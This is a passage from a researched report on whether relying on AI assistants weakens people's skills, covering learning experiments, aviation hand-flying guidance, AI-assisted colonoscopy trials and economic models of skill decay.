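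Shen and Tamkin gave 52 working programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a programming library that was new to all of them. More than half had at least seven years' experience. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write all the code. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group then averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for the others. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance.

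The largest gap was on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. Programmers who worked without AI had typically run into three errors during the tasks, while those with AI had run into one. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught programmers about the library. If so, AI took away practice that programmers need for checking AI-written code. However, the exercise lasted about an hour, and the programmers didn't need to know the library for their jobs.

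### Do people give up sooner?

Liu and colleagues told participants they could skip any problem and would not be penalized for wrong answers. They treated skipping as a sign of giving up. In the first experiment, people who had used the chatbot skipped 20% of the test problems, compared with 11% for the comparison group. In the third, the figures were 8% and 1%, counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. In the second experiment, which was the best controlled, they were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that AI makes people less persistent is therefore weaker than the evidence that it lowers their scores.

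The two results also overlap, because a skipped problem counted as a wrong answer. In the second experiment, people who had used the chatbot solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with about 83% in the comparison group. Some of the six-point gap in scores may therefore reflect lower effort rather than lower ability, the same difficulty as with the Polish colonoscopy results.

These participants earned the same however many problems they solved, so they had no financial reason to avoid skipping. A purchasing manager has more reason to keep going, because they have to answer for a bad contract. But much of the work behind a good decision is also optional. The manager earns nothing extra for calling one more of a supplier's customers, and may stop doing it if it begins to feel slow.

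Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner after using AI. Getting answers within seconds may change how long people expect a task to take, so that working alone feels harder than it used to. People who seldom work alone may also never learn what they can do. The experiments didn't test either explanation. Participants may instead have been annoyed to lose a useful tool halfway through. In the second experiment, the comparison group also lost a sidebar with a few familiar examples, but that is much less annoying than losing a chatbot that does the work.

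### Answers, hints and explanations

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot:

| Main use of the chatbot | People | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Getting hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not using it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No chatbot available (comparison group) | 277 | 77% | 7% |

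The harm was mostly among people who had asked for answers. Those who asked for hints did about as well as the comparison group. All four groups had done similarly on the easy problems at the start, which suggests they began with similar skill.

However, people who ignored the chatbot scored 12 points higher than people who never had one. Neither group got AI help, so the difference probably comes from the kind of people who choose to ignore a chatbot. Those people may have been better at fractions or more determined, in ways that three easy problems couldn't show. People who ask for hints may likewise differ from people who ask for answers, which could explain some of the gap between them.

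Bastani's experiment avoids this problem because the researchers assigned classes to the ordinary chatbot or the tutor. The tutor's instructions included the correct solution to each problem, a list of common mistakes, and a direction to give hints without revealing the full solution. Students using the tutor scored nearly 65% in practice, more than double the comparison group's score, but the two groups' exam scores were almost identical.

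The tutor therefore avoided the harm but did not help students learn more, despite their success in practice. Students who used it believed it had improved their exam performance, and those with the ordinary chatbot did not realise that theirs had suffered. Unlike the chatbot, the tutor had the correct solutions and gave hints instead of answers, so the hints may not be the only reason it avoided the harm. But the chatbot's errors of logic had little effect on exam performance, so withholding answers probably mattered more than having the correct solutions.

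Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the programmers in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
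| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The last approach looks much like handing over the whole task, except that the programmers then made sure they understood the result. If it works, people could get the AI's answer first and still learn, as long as they question it afterwards. But only two people did this, and they chose the approach themselves, so they may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with.

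Some programmers retyped the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it. They took longer but did no better on the quiz. Deliberate inefficiency may therefore not keep people in practice unless they spend the extra time thinking about the problem.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to measure that thinking time. In their experiment, 124 people put six objects in order using five logical clues. Everyone first worked alone. For the next 20 minutes, some could pay a small part of their winnings to have a simulated AI, which was always right, reveal where one object belonged. Then everyone worked alone again.

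The researchers varied the price of AI help at random. People offered cheap help asked for it about twice as often as people offered expensive help. From the first phase to the last, the cheap-help group improved by 1.32 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for the expensive-help group and 1.95 for the group with no help. This is the order one would expect if AI hinders learning, but the differences could be due to chance. In the last phase, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took significantly longer on each puzzle.

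Wu and colleagues then modelled how much each person's ability changed:

δ = α₀ + α₁θ + α₂S + error

Here δ is the change in ability, θ is ability at the start, and S is the share of time on each puzzle that the person spent working before asking for help, averaged across puzzles. The estimate of α₂ was 0.125 (95% interval from 0.002 to 0.246), meaning that people who worked longer before asking tended to improve more. When the researchers replaced S with the number of requests for help, the estimate was almost zero (0.0004, from −0.122 to 0.124).

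This supports the idea that how much people think before using AI matters more than how often they use it. The support is limited because the two intervals overlap considerably and the first barely excludes zero. Time spent working alone was also only slightly better than the number of requests at predicting results for people whose data were not used to fit the model. And since nobody assigned people to think for longer, more motivated participants may have both waited before asking and learned more.

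What the AI tells people may matter as well as when they ask. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 chess study by Poulidis and colleagues, in which the effects of AI help depended on whether it told players what to do or only directed their attention. A player who is only shown where to look still has to find the move. Similarly, an AI could tell the purchasing manager that nobody has checked how the new supplier copes with surges in demand, and leave the choice of supplier to the manager.

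### Does the gap last?

Most of these experiments tested people within minutes of removing the AI. Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* tested people after 45 days. The participants, 120 business students in Brazil, had two weeks to prepare a short presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT, and half were told to use only books, articles and ordinary web searches. On a surprise multiple-choice test in January 2025, the ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the others 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations.

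The ChatGPT group had also studied for much less time, an average of 3.2 hours against 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for this, the gap fell from 11 points to 6.5. Much of the harm may therefore come from studying less, though a lower score still hurts a student who has to pass an exam. Nobody tested how the ChatGPT group would have scored if they had used the 2.6 hours they saved to keep studying.

Other features of the experiment make the result less certain. Only 85 of the 120 students took the final test, and Barcaui did not check whether the comparison group had avoided AI. Barcaui also did not test the students straight after the presentations. The article's curves show the ChatGPT group forgetting faster, but they are based on the assumption that both groups started at 100%. The groups may have forgotten at the same rate after learning different amounts.

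Studies of medical students have had different results. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention* reports that students who studied with AI remembered more than those who studied traditionally, by 1.39 standard deviations after a week and 1.01 after a month. Effects that large are rare in education. The paper suggests that students may have paid more attention because the method was new to them, which would also fit with the gap narrowing. It also found that some students questioned the AI actively while others just copied from it. *ChatGPT as a Learning Tool for Medical Students* reports a randomised trial in which students with ChatGPT did better on the first quizzes than students using their institution's materials, but the two groups did not differ significantly in what they retained.

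A widely reported essay-writing study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) adds little to this. *ChatGPT and "cognitive debt"* (Kovanovic and Marrone, 2025) discussed the idea under a headline suggesting that AI "might be hurting your brain's ability to think". Wu and colleagues cite Kosmyna's study as evidence that AI may weaken people's later unaided writing, but Liu and colleagues list it among studies with small samples. A larger version would be useful because essay writing has no single right answer.

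### When people do better afterwards

AI can also teach people things they keep. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people in four areas of mathematics. People given help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people given none. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference could be due to chance.

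This experiment's comparison group had no help, while Liu's saw the correct solution after each mistake and Shen and Tamkin's could search the web. AI looks better when it is compared with no help. That may be the right comparison for a trainee buyer in a small firm with nobody to ask, but a trainee who sits beside an experienced manager already has a good source of help.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied call-centre workers on the job and found that they kept their gains in speed during AI outages. The outages were unplanned, so the workers couldn't prepare for them as people might for a test. But customers tend to bring the same problems, so workers can handle many of them with stock replies. This kind of learning should help with routine parts of purchasing, such as knowing what to ask for in a quotation, but it is less likely to help with a choice between two suppliers that depends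 on facts specific to the firm.

Professional Go players also improved with the help of AI, and they had to learn something harder than stock replies. They all gained access at about the same time to programs that could beat them, so there is no good comparison group of players who went without. Still, they can learn from AI in a way that resembles the more successful approaches in the experiments, because they have to think for themselves during a game.

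Sometimes the benefit disappears when the AI is taken away. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which non-technical consultants could do data science with AI but no longer could without it, which led Wiles and colleagues to compare AI to an exoskeleton. Shen and Tamkin also cite a study in which AI improved people's work on tasks such as writing a performance review, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks they did alone.

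The strongest evidence that experienced people can gain from AI help is still the trial with senior patent lawyers, who had to judge the AI's drafts.

### Learning less and losing skill

The experiments that found harm were short, and most involved something people were still learning:

| Experiment | Time spent with AI | Wait before the unaided test | What people knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
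| Liu and colleagues | Less than 15 minutes | None | Skills taught at school, probably rusty |
| Bastani and colleagues | Part of four 90-minute sessions | None | Topics their teachers had already covered |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | None | Programming, but not this library |
| Wu and colleagues | Up to 20 minutes | A short break | Little, since the puzzles were designed for beginners |
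| Barcaui | About three hours over two weeks | 45 days | No formal training in the subject |

In Wu's experiment, which tested people before and after, all three groups improved, and the people with cheap AI help improved least. If the help harmed them, it did so by reducing how much they learned. The same is probably true in Liu's second experiment, since adults don't forget how to multiply fractions in a quarter of an hour. People who had used the chatbot for answers scored 11 points lower at the end than at the start, while the comparison group's score rose by one point. But the test at the start contained only one-step problems, and two of the three problems at the end were harder. The comparison group apparently learned enough during practice to keep up, and the people who had asked for answers didn't.

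Liu's experiments may still be the most relevant to an experienced manager, because the participants had learned fractions years earlier and most had probably let the skill go rusty. Practising on their own refreshed it more than copying answers did. On this reading, each decision that the purchasing manager hands to AI is a missed chance to refresh a skill. Missing one makes almost no difference, but research on skill decay suggests that missing them all for six months or more would weaken the skill considerably. Liu and colleagues say it is unknown whether the effects they found build up or wear off with daily use, so the six-point gap can't be multiplied by the number of working days in a year.

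Work often mixes old skills with new ones. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* groups studies by whether people were still forming the skill, and places Shen and Tamkin's study between the two groups. Their programmers were experienced but had to learn an unfamiliar tool. A purchasing manager who starts buying from a new country is in the same position, and with AI help could fail to learn about that market while remaining good at the rest of the job.

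All five experiments used tasks with right answers rather than ambiguous decisions, and the people who worked alone often found out those answers. Liu's comparison group saw the solution to every fraction problem they got wrong, and Shen and Tamkin's programmers could run their code to see whether it worked. That feedback is probably a large part of why they learned from working unaided. People who choose a supplier on their own rarely get such clear feedback, so those who hand ambiguous decisions to AI may forgo less learning than these experiments suggest.

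## Does regular work without AI keep skills alive, and what does it cost?

Regulators, employers and medical societies often recommend regular work without automation, but few researchers have tested whether it preserves a skill over months or years. The evidence is better for people who are still learning, because psychologists have spent decades comparing easier and harder ways to teach. For people who are already skilled, the evidence comes mainly from experience in aviation and a few short experiments.

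### When struggle helps people learn

Much of the case for protected struggle goes back to the psychologist Robert Bjork, who coined the term "desirable difficulties" in the 1990s. Bjork distinguished performance, which is how well people do during practice, from learning, which is what they can still do later. Spreading practice over several days, or trying to recall material instead of rereading it, makes performance worse but improves learning. In a 2006 experiment by Roediger and Karpicke, students read a short passage and then either reread it or wrote down what they remembered. Those who reread it recalled more after five minutes (81% against 75%) but less after a week (42% against 56%).

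A trainee buyer who reads an AI's well-argued recommendation is like the students who reread the passage. The reasoning seems familiar, but nothing tests whether the trainee could have produced it.

Difficulty can also waste time. Robert and Elizabeth Bjork have warned that it stops being desirable when learners lack the knowledge to overcome it. John Sweller and others found that beginners often learn more from studying solved problems than from solving problems themselves, because searching for a solution uses up the attention they need to understand it. This advantage shrinks as people gain experience, and can reverse. A trainee buyer in their first week may therefore learn little from spending a day alone comparing two quotations without knowing what to look for.

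Manu Kapur's research on "productive failure" suggests that even beginners can benefit from struggling with a problem first if someone teaches them afterwards. In one experiment, students who had never learned about standard deviation had to invent a way to measure which footballer scored most consistently. They generally failed to find the standard method. A teacher then explained it and compared it with the students' own attempts. On later tests, these students understood the concept better than students who had been taught first, and did the calculations about as well.

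In 2021, Sinha and Kapur combined 53 studies and found that people who tried problems before being taught learned more, by 0.36 standard deviations on average. The results favoured teaching first for children in the second to fifth grades, and for general skills not tied to a particular subject. The result for general skills suggests that employers are more likely to improve people's judgment through practice on the actual work than through puzzles or brainstorming without AI.

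Kapur's students eventually learned the right method. Nobody can give a trainee buyer the right answer in the same way, but an experienced colleague can point out that the trainee never asked what a stoppage would cost. If the trainee struggles alone to pick a supplier and gets no feedback, the time may be wasted.

The oil company Shell uses a similar sequence. According to BCG, a consulting firm, junior staff at Shell must frame a problem, test their assumptions and produce a first analysis before using AI to refine it. BCG reports that they ask better questions, give clearer reasons for decisions and progress faster towards working independently. However, it gives no figures and mentions no comparison group, and it advises companies on this kind of problem. Kapur's research supports having trainees try first, but an AI that refines their analysis doesn't necessarily teach them. If they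 replace their own analysis with the AI's better one without comparing the two, they probably miss much of the learning.

### Making trainees wait for AI

Staged access means letting people use AI only after they have reached a certain standard or handled a minimum number of cases without it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) lists it among the methods institutions use to keep workers involved in AI-assisted work. The main difficulty is deciding how long people should wait.

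In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues set out the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, which represents doctors who perform examinations such as colonoscopy. They say that doctors should have basic competence in standard procedures before using AI. In an anonymous vote, 93% of the experts involved agreed. The statement is expert opinion, because there were too few prospective studies to grade the evidence formally. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that no study directly supports it, and they make no recommendation on whether trainees should start with AI immediately or after learning the basics.

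Studies of how trainees improve also differ on the number of cases needed. Pedersen and colleagues cite one in which trainees' adenoma detection rose after more than 140 supervised colonoscopies. The thresholds for adequate detection were 325 colonoscopies in male patients and 539 in female patients. In another study, detection did not change after the first 300. These figures describe how long trainees take to learn without AI, and nobody has shown that giving them AI sooner would do lasting harm.

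Training with AI might even help doctors build skills. Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, argue against withholding AI from trainees. They cite a cohort study in which doctors who had trained with detection software later found more than doctors who had trained conventionally. They also note that trainees who learn with a display showing the scope's position can adapt to working without it. But in a cohort study, doctors or their hospitals choose the training, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Lei and colleagues also warn that introducing AI too early could cause dependency and automation bias.

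Withholding AI from trainees may also harm patients more than withholding it from experts. In the Norwegian study, the software helped only the inexperienced doctors, so Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving trainees priority for AI. If a trainee had to do 300 colonoscopies without it, and the same 7.6-percentage-point gain applied, about 23 more patients would leave with undetected polyps of at least 5 millimetres.

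A supervisor could prevent much of this harm by checking the trainee's work. The trainee could search a section of the colon without AI, and the supervisor could then search it again with the AI on. This would take longer, but the patient would still benefit from the software, and the trainee would find out immediately what they had missed. A purchasing department could do the same more easily. The trainee would write an analysis, and the manager would compare it with the AI's before anyone signed a contract.

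### Advice to fly by hand

Aviation has long accepted some inefficiency to keep pilots in practice. An autopilot does much of the work of flying, so pilots who switch it off are less free to watch for other problems. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights, at least occasionally for a whole departure or arrival, and potentially for an entire flight. The captain decides when this is appropriate, considering factors such as weather, traffic and the crew's experience.

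This advice isn't binding, and neither are the recommendations for European airlines in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator. But American airline pilots must practise flying by hand in a simulator with unreliable speed readings, the failure that began the Air France 447 disaster. The FAA also tells airlines to avoid quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. This is sensible, since researchers have not established how much hand-flying is enough.

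On ordinary flights, many pilots get little practice at flying by hand. Barry (2018), in *How long do pilots really spend on autopilot?*, analysed a year of data from a single fleet of Airbus A319s, covering about 14,000 flights that averaged just under 72 minutes in the air. On 95% of them, pilots flew by hand for less than seven minutes and 20 seconds, including after take-off and before landing. The data predate the FAA's 2022 guidance, so they can't show whether it changed how much pilots fly by hand.

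Airlines' own rules are one reason. IATA, the airlines' trade association, surveyed 5,650 pilots for its *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020). Of those who answered the question, 36% said their airline allowed and supported manual flying without limits. The share was 57% among pilots based in Europe and 13% among those in the Middle East and North Africa. Most airlines with limits still allow some hand-flying, but 1,238 of 4,044 pilots said their airline's policy was to switch the autopilot on as soon as possible after take-off and off as late as possible before landing. Pilots with strong views may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the industry.

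Some pilots also avoid hand-flying because they fear punishment. Airlines monitor flight data for deviations from the expected path, and a pilot who is practising is more likely to deviate. One pilot told IATA that the airline used the data to punish people, and that "no one takes risks flying manually." Five years later, respondents to a survey of just over 20 airlines by the aviation company IDT mentioned the same fear (Halldale, *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, 2025). One respondent added that less experienced pilots practised manual flying less than experienced ones, although they presumably need it more.

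Deliberate inefficiency therefore requires an organisation to tolerate worse results while people practise. Suppose the firm asks the purchasing manager to settle one contract in five without AI, but still judges the manager on the price of every contract. The manager then has a good reason to consult the AI quietly, or to work unaided only on contracts that hardly matter.

Practice must also cover the skill that is fading. The Boeing 747 pilots tested by Casner and colleagues had kept most of their hand-flying skill but struggled with navigation and diagnosis. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but keeps following the computer's course practises handling the controls but gets little practice at working out where the aircraft is. To address this, the FAA recommends exercises such as flying a visual approach from 20 miles out without the usual guidance. Similarly, a manager who writes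 their own emails but asks AI which supplier to choose gets little practice at judging suppliers.

None of these sources tested whether pilots become more skilled when their airlines encourage hand-flying. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 airline pilots, links automation to a loss of fine control, which suggests that practice matters. Testing the advice would mean randomly assigning some pilots extra hand-flying and comparing their skills with the other pilots' a year later.

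### Returning control at intervals

Researchers have tested a shorter form of unaided practice, in which an automated task periodically returns to manual control. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people work on a flight simulation for three 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines, and they had to notice when that system failed.

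During the first 40 minutes, all the groups were poor at noticing failures. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In a second group, only those who had been monitoring poorly took over. The task stayed automated throughout for the comparison groups. Afterward, both groups that had used manual control noticed significantly more failures than before.

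This is experimental evidence that a short period of manual work can help people catch a machine's errors. It doesn't show that the practice preserved a skill, because the participants had used the automation for less than an hour and had no time to forget how to do the task. The manual period may have reminded them what to look for, or broken the monotony. The results also don't show whether the benefit would last until the next day.

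The second group's results may help organisations spend less on practice. If they can measure how well people monitor a system, they may be able to reserve manual work for those who need it. The purchasing manager's firm could occasionally plant an error in an AI recommendation, such as an out-of-date delivery record, and schedule more unaided work for people who miss it. BCG describes companies that do something similar in training, exposing staff to invented facts and unexpected answers from AI. These drills are also untested as a way to preserve judgment.

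### Keeping a backup, and checking that it works

US Navy officers once learned celestial navigation, which uses a sextant and the positions of stars to locate a ship. The Naval Academy dropped the requirement in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation had made the skill seem obsolete, and restored some teaching in 2015 because of concern that an enemy could disrupt the satellites.

The Navy acted because of the risk of losing the satellites, not because of any trial of the training. The precedent supports keeping a backup that doesn't share the main system's weaknesses, since officers could still navigate by the stars after an attack on satellites. It is weaker evidence that a little teaching keeps people competent. An officer who learned to use a sextant at 20 and never touched one again would probably be slow and inaccurate with it at 35, although they might relearn it faster than a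 beginner would learn it.

Employers have begun to schedule AI-free sessions. BCG describes an Indian bank that holds one on the first Friday of each month, with case studies, design exercises, team reviews and briefings. An American telecommunications company is introducing a yearly three-day event where teams build prototypes without AI. Neither example is evidence that such sessions preserve skills. In BCG's survey of 70 executives, only about one company in ten had an organisation-wide strategy or targeted initiatives against deskilling, and a third had not explicitly discussed the problem.

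How often people need to practise probably depends on the skill. Casner and colleagues point to the rules for American pilots, which let them go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight if they carry no passengers. To fly on instruments, which is more mentally demanding, they can go only six months. Six months is close to Tatel's estimate of how long people take to lose half their gains in accuracy, so a yearly session may come too late for someone who does no unaided work in between. A monthly session looks more promising, provided people use it to make decisions like the ones they face at work. Listening to a briefing about the industry would not give the purchasing manager much practice at choosing a supplier.

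Periodic tests without AI show whether practice is working. Mori and colleagues recommend that clinics monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after introducing AI, and consider withdrawing the software if performance suffers. They add that clinics "might" need a period without AI to see how it has affected doctors' own abilities. In their vote, 92% agreed on the monitoring. This is also expert opinion, but monitoring needs less evidence to justify it than compulsory practice does, because it is meant to find out whether a problem exists.

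BCG reports that managers at CNIL, France's data protection authority, assess how well employees challenge AI outputs. The assessment gives employees a reason to pay attention, but it doesn't test whether they can work without AI. An employee could be good at questioning the AI's analysis and still be unable to produce one without AI.

### What unaided practice could cost patients

A worked example shows how costs and benefits might compare. It is only illustrative, because it combines results from different countries and assumes that a given amount of practice would prevent a given loss of skill, which nobody has shown.

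The estimate of AI's benefit comes from *Efficacy of Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia in a Randomized Trial*, published in 2020. Repici, Badalamenti and colleagues randomly assigned 685 patients at three Italian centres to colonoscopy with or without detection software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it, a difference of 14.4 percentage points. Medtronic, which distributes the software, lent the equipment. Repici and the senior author disclosed consulting fees from the company, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet.

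Suppose a clinic performs colonoscopies on 1,000 patients, 100 of them without AI to keep its doctors in practice. If AI helps as much as it did in the Italian trial, about 14 patients will have adenomas that the doctors miss but would have found with AI.

Suppose also that this practice prevents unaided detection from falling by six points, the size of the disputed fall in Poland. The benefit appears whenever the AI is unavailable, because the doctors then find adenomas in six more patients per hundred than they otherwise would. The clinic breaks even when

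n × d = m × g

where m is the number of patients examined without AI for practice, g is the increase in detection from AI, n is the number of patients examined while the AI is unavailable, and d is the fall in unaided detection that practice prevents. This gives

n = (100 × 0.144) / 0.06 = 240

The AI would therefore have to be unavailable for 240 of the remaining 900 patients, or nearly three months if the clinic sees 1,000 patients a year. If the outages were spread through the year, they would give doctors more practice than the 100 planned cases, so the clinic would hardly need to schedule any. If there were a single three-month outage, doctors would probably regain some skill during it, so the earlier practice would be worth less than the calculation assumes.

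The result is sensitive to how much AI helps. Sánchez sets the Italian trial beside one by Wang and colleagues, in which AI raised adenoma detection from 20.3% to 29.1%. The table adds the Norwegian results and keeps the other assumptions the same:

| Source of the estimate | Increase in detection with AI | Extra patients with missed growths per 100 examined for practice | Patients examined during outages to break even |
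|---|---|---|---|
| Repici and colleagues | 14.4 points | About 14 | 240 |
| Wang and colleagues | 8.8 points | About 9 | 147 |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 7.6 points | About 8 | 127 |
| Norway, experienced doctors | None measured | About 0 | About 0 |

The Norwegian rows cover polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so they are only roughly comparable with the others. Still, AI often seems to help less in routine care than in trials. Mori and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies in everyday practice, which found that the software did not increase detection. Where that is true, patients lose little or nothing when doctors switch it off for practice.

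### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation counts a benefit only when the AI is off, but doctors who keep their own skills sharp may also notice growths that the software misses or dismiss more of its false alarms. Even a small improvement would matter because it would apply to every patient examined with AI. If unaided practice raised detection with AI on by 1.6 percentage points, doctors would find adenomas in about 14 more of the remaining 900 patients, enough to offset the detections lost in the 100 practice cases even with no outages.

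Nobody has measured whether practice has this effect in colonoscopy. The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues makes it plausible, since people noticed more of the automation's failures after doing the task themselves. But those participants had been watching a system and seldom had to step in. A doctor using AI still moves the scope and examines the bowel throughout, so a session without AI may make less difference.

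The calculation also treats all missed adenomas as equally serious. In the Italian trial, many of the extra growths found with AI were 5 millimetres or less, and most of those would never become cancer. As Sánchez points out, neither that trial nor Wang's measured cancer cases or deaths. The 14 patients therefore can't be counted as 14 future cancers, and a doctor may find some of their adenomas at a later examination. The same applies to the growths that practice would help doctors find during outages, because any that the Polish doctors missed were probably mostly small.

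The six-point benefit is the weakest assumption. If AI caused the fall in Poland, the doctors were not protected by doing almost half of their colonoscopies without it, so reserving one case in ten is unlikely to protect anyone's skills. If the fall came from a change in patients, there may have been no loss of skill to prevent. The Japanese doctors also worked regularly without AI, and their unaided results held up, but the study had no group that stopped unaided work altogether. Neither study can show how much practice is enough, or whether practice needs feedback and a deliberate effort to improve.

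### Why simulators are often the better choice

Doctors could practice without AI on a simulator, searching recorded colonoscopies that contain known polyps, so no patient would lose the benefit of the software. If each recording took about seven minutes, roughly the time doctors in the Italian trial spent withdrawing the scope, 100 of them would take about 12 hours. The clinic could also choose difficult cases that a doctor might otherwise see only once in several years.

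Practising on recordings can also give doctors better feedback than examining real patients. A doctor who misses a polyp during a live examination usually never finds out, so they can repeat the same mistake many times when practising without AI. With a recording, they can see immediately what they missed. Lei and colleagues propose simulations in which the AI and the doctor disagree, which would let people practise rejecting bad advice as well as working without any.

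Simulators have limits. A recording doesn't train a doctor to move the scope and expose hidden parts of the colon. In aviation, Halldale reports that IDT's president, Sunjoo Advani, argued that simulators are forgiving and can't fully reproduce the fatigue, busy traffic and surprise of a real flight. If doctors' unaided detection falls because they make less effort on ordinary days, they may search carefully in the simulator and then return to their old habits with the next patient. In that case, some unaided work with real patients would be useful, preferably by experienced doctors whom AI barely helps, or with a second check to protect the patient.

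The purchasing manager can build a simulator from old contracts. A colleague removes the outcome from a file, and the manager chooses a supplier using only what the firm knew at the time, then sees how the supplier the firm chose performed. The manager could work through several files in an afternoon without raising the firm's costs on a current contract. But a file contains only the information somebody thought to ask for. To practise finding out what is missing, the manager still has to settle some live contracts without AI, ideally ones where a mistake would cost little and the firm can check the AI's recommendation before signing.

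## Will firms and workers pay to preserve skill?

Even cheap practice, such as choosing suppliers from old contract files, takes paid working time. A firm that skips it saves the time now and loses the skill later, perhaps after the purchasing manager has moved to another employer. Economists have studied this problem in job training since the 1960s, and in 2026 several groups published mathematical models of how it works with AI. In many of these models, well-informed people let a valuable skill fade because they gain from doing so. Researchers have tested few of the models' predictions.

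### Who pays for a skill that can leave

Singh and colleagues recount the economist Gary Becker's 1962 argument that workers themselves pay for training that is equally useful to every employer. Once trained, they can earn a higher wage elsewhere, so a firm that paid for the training would have to match that wage and would recover none of the cost. Workers therefore pay by accepting lower wages while they learn.

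Suppose regular unaided practice costs the firm £5,000 a year and makes the purchasing manager worth £8,000 a year more to any employer. If other firms offer the manager £8,000 more, the manager's own firm has to match them and ends up £5,000 worse off, even though the practice is worth more than it costs. The manager could instead take a £5,000 pay cut in return for the practice and still gain £3,000 a year, but would agree to this only after realising that the skill would otherwise fade.

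Other employers must also recognise the skill. If they can't tell a good judge of suppliers from a poor one, they won't bid for the manager, and the firm keeps the benefit of the practice. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke showed in the 1990s that firms may pay for general training when labour-market conditions keep wages from rising in line with skill. But if the manager's own firm can't recognise good judgment either, it has little reason to pay for it.

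### A loss that everyone can foresee

Ignorance is not the only reason for letting a skill fade. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, assume that whoever decides how much a worker uses AI knows exactly what it will do to the worker's skill. Output at any moment is

p = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

where u is the share of work that goes to AI and S is the worker's skill. The first part is what the worker produces alone. In the second part, α is what the AI adds regardless of who uses it, β is how much more it adds in skilled hands, and γ makes the gains shrink as people hand over harder tasks. Skill changes over time according to

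dS/dt = κS̄(1 − u) − κS

where S̄ is the worker's full potential and κ is the speed of both learning and forgetting. If u stays the same, skill settles at S̄(1 − u), so someone who gives half of their work to AI ends up with half of their potential.

The simplest case is β = 1, in which the AI helps novices and experts equally. Output is then S + αu − γu², and the best level of AI use is

u* = [α − κS̄/(δ + κ)] / 2γ

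where δ is the discount rate. A rate of 0.1 means that output a year from now counts for about 10% less than output today. The fraction κS̄/(δ + κ) is the present value of the skill that AI use will cost.

In one of their illustrations, Caosun and Aral set γ and S̄ to 1, κ to 0.3 and δ to 0.1. If α is also 1, the best choice is to give AI an eighth of the work (u = 0.125). A worker who starts at full skill, and would produce 1 without AI, then follows this path:

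| Years after adopting AI | Skill | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| 7 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Eventually | 0.88 | 0.98 |

After about seven years, the worker produces less than before AI arrived, and output never recovers. But total discounted output is 10.16, compared with 10 without AI, because the early gains count for more than the later losses. Warning people about skill loss would therefore not change the decision here, since the decision-maker has already taken it into account.

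With these values, a permanent loss occurs when α is between 0.75 and 1.25. A weaker AI isn't worth using, and a stronger one raises output even in the long run. The loss is also small, peaking at about 1.6% of output when α is 1.

The loss of skill is much larger, at 12.5%. A firm that measured only output would barely notice it unless the AI became unavailable, in which case output would fall to about 0.88. Skill would then take about 2.3 years to regain half of what was lost. The model assumes that the AI never fails, so the calculation leaves out the main practical reason for having a fallback.

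### When the loss becomes a trap

Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" for cases in which AI leaves a worker worse off over a lifetime than having no AI at all. In their model, this can't happen if the worker decides how much to use AI, because a worker who accepts a later loss of skill does so for early gains they prefer. It can happen if the person deciding cares less about the future than the worker does, or ignores what the skill is worth to the worker outside the firm.

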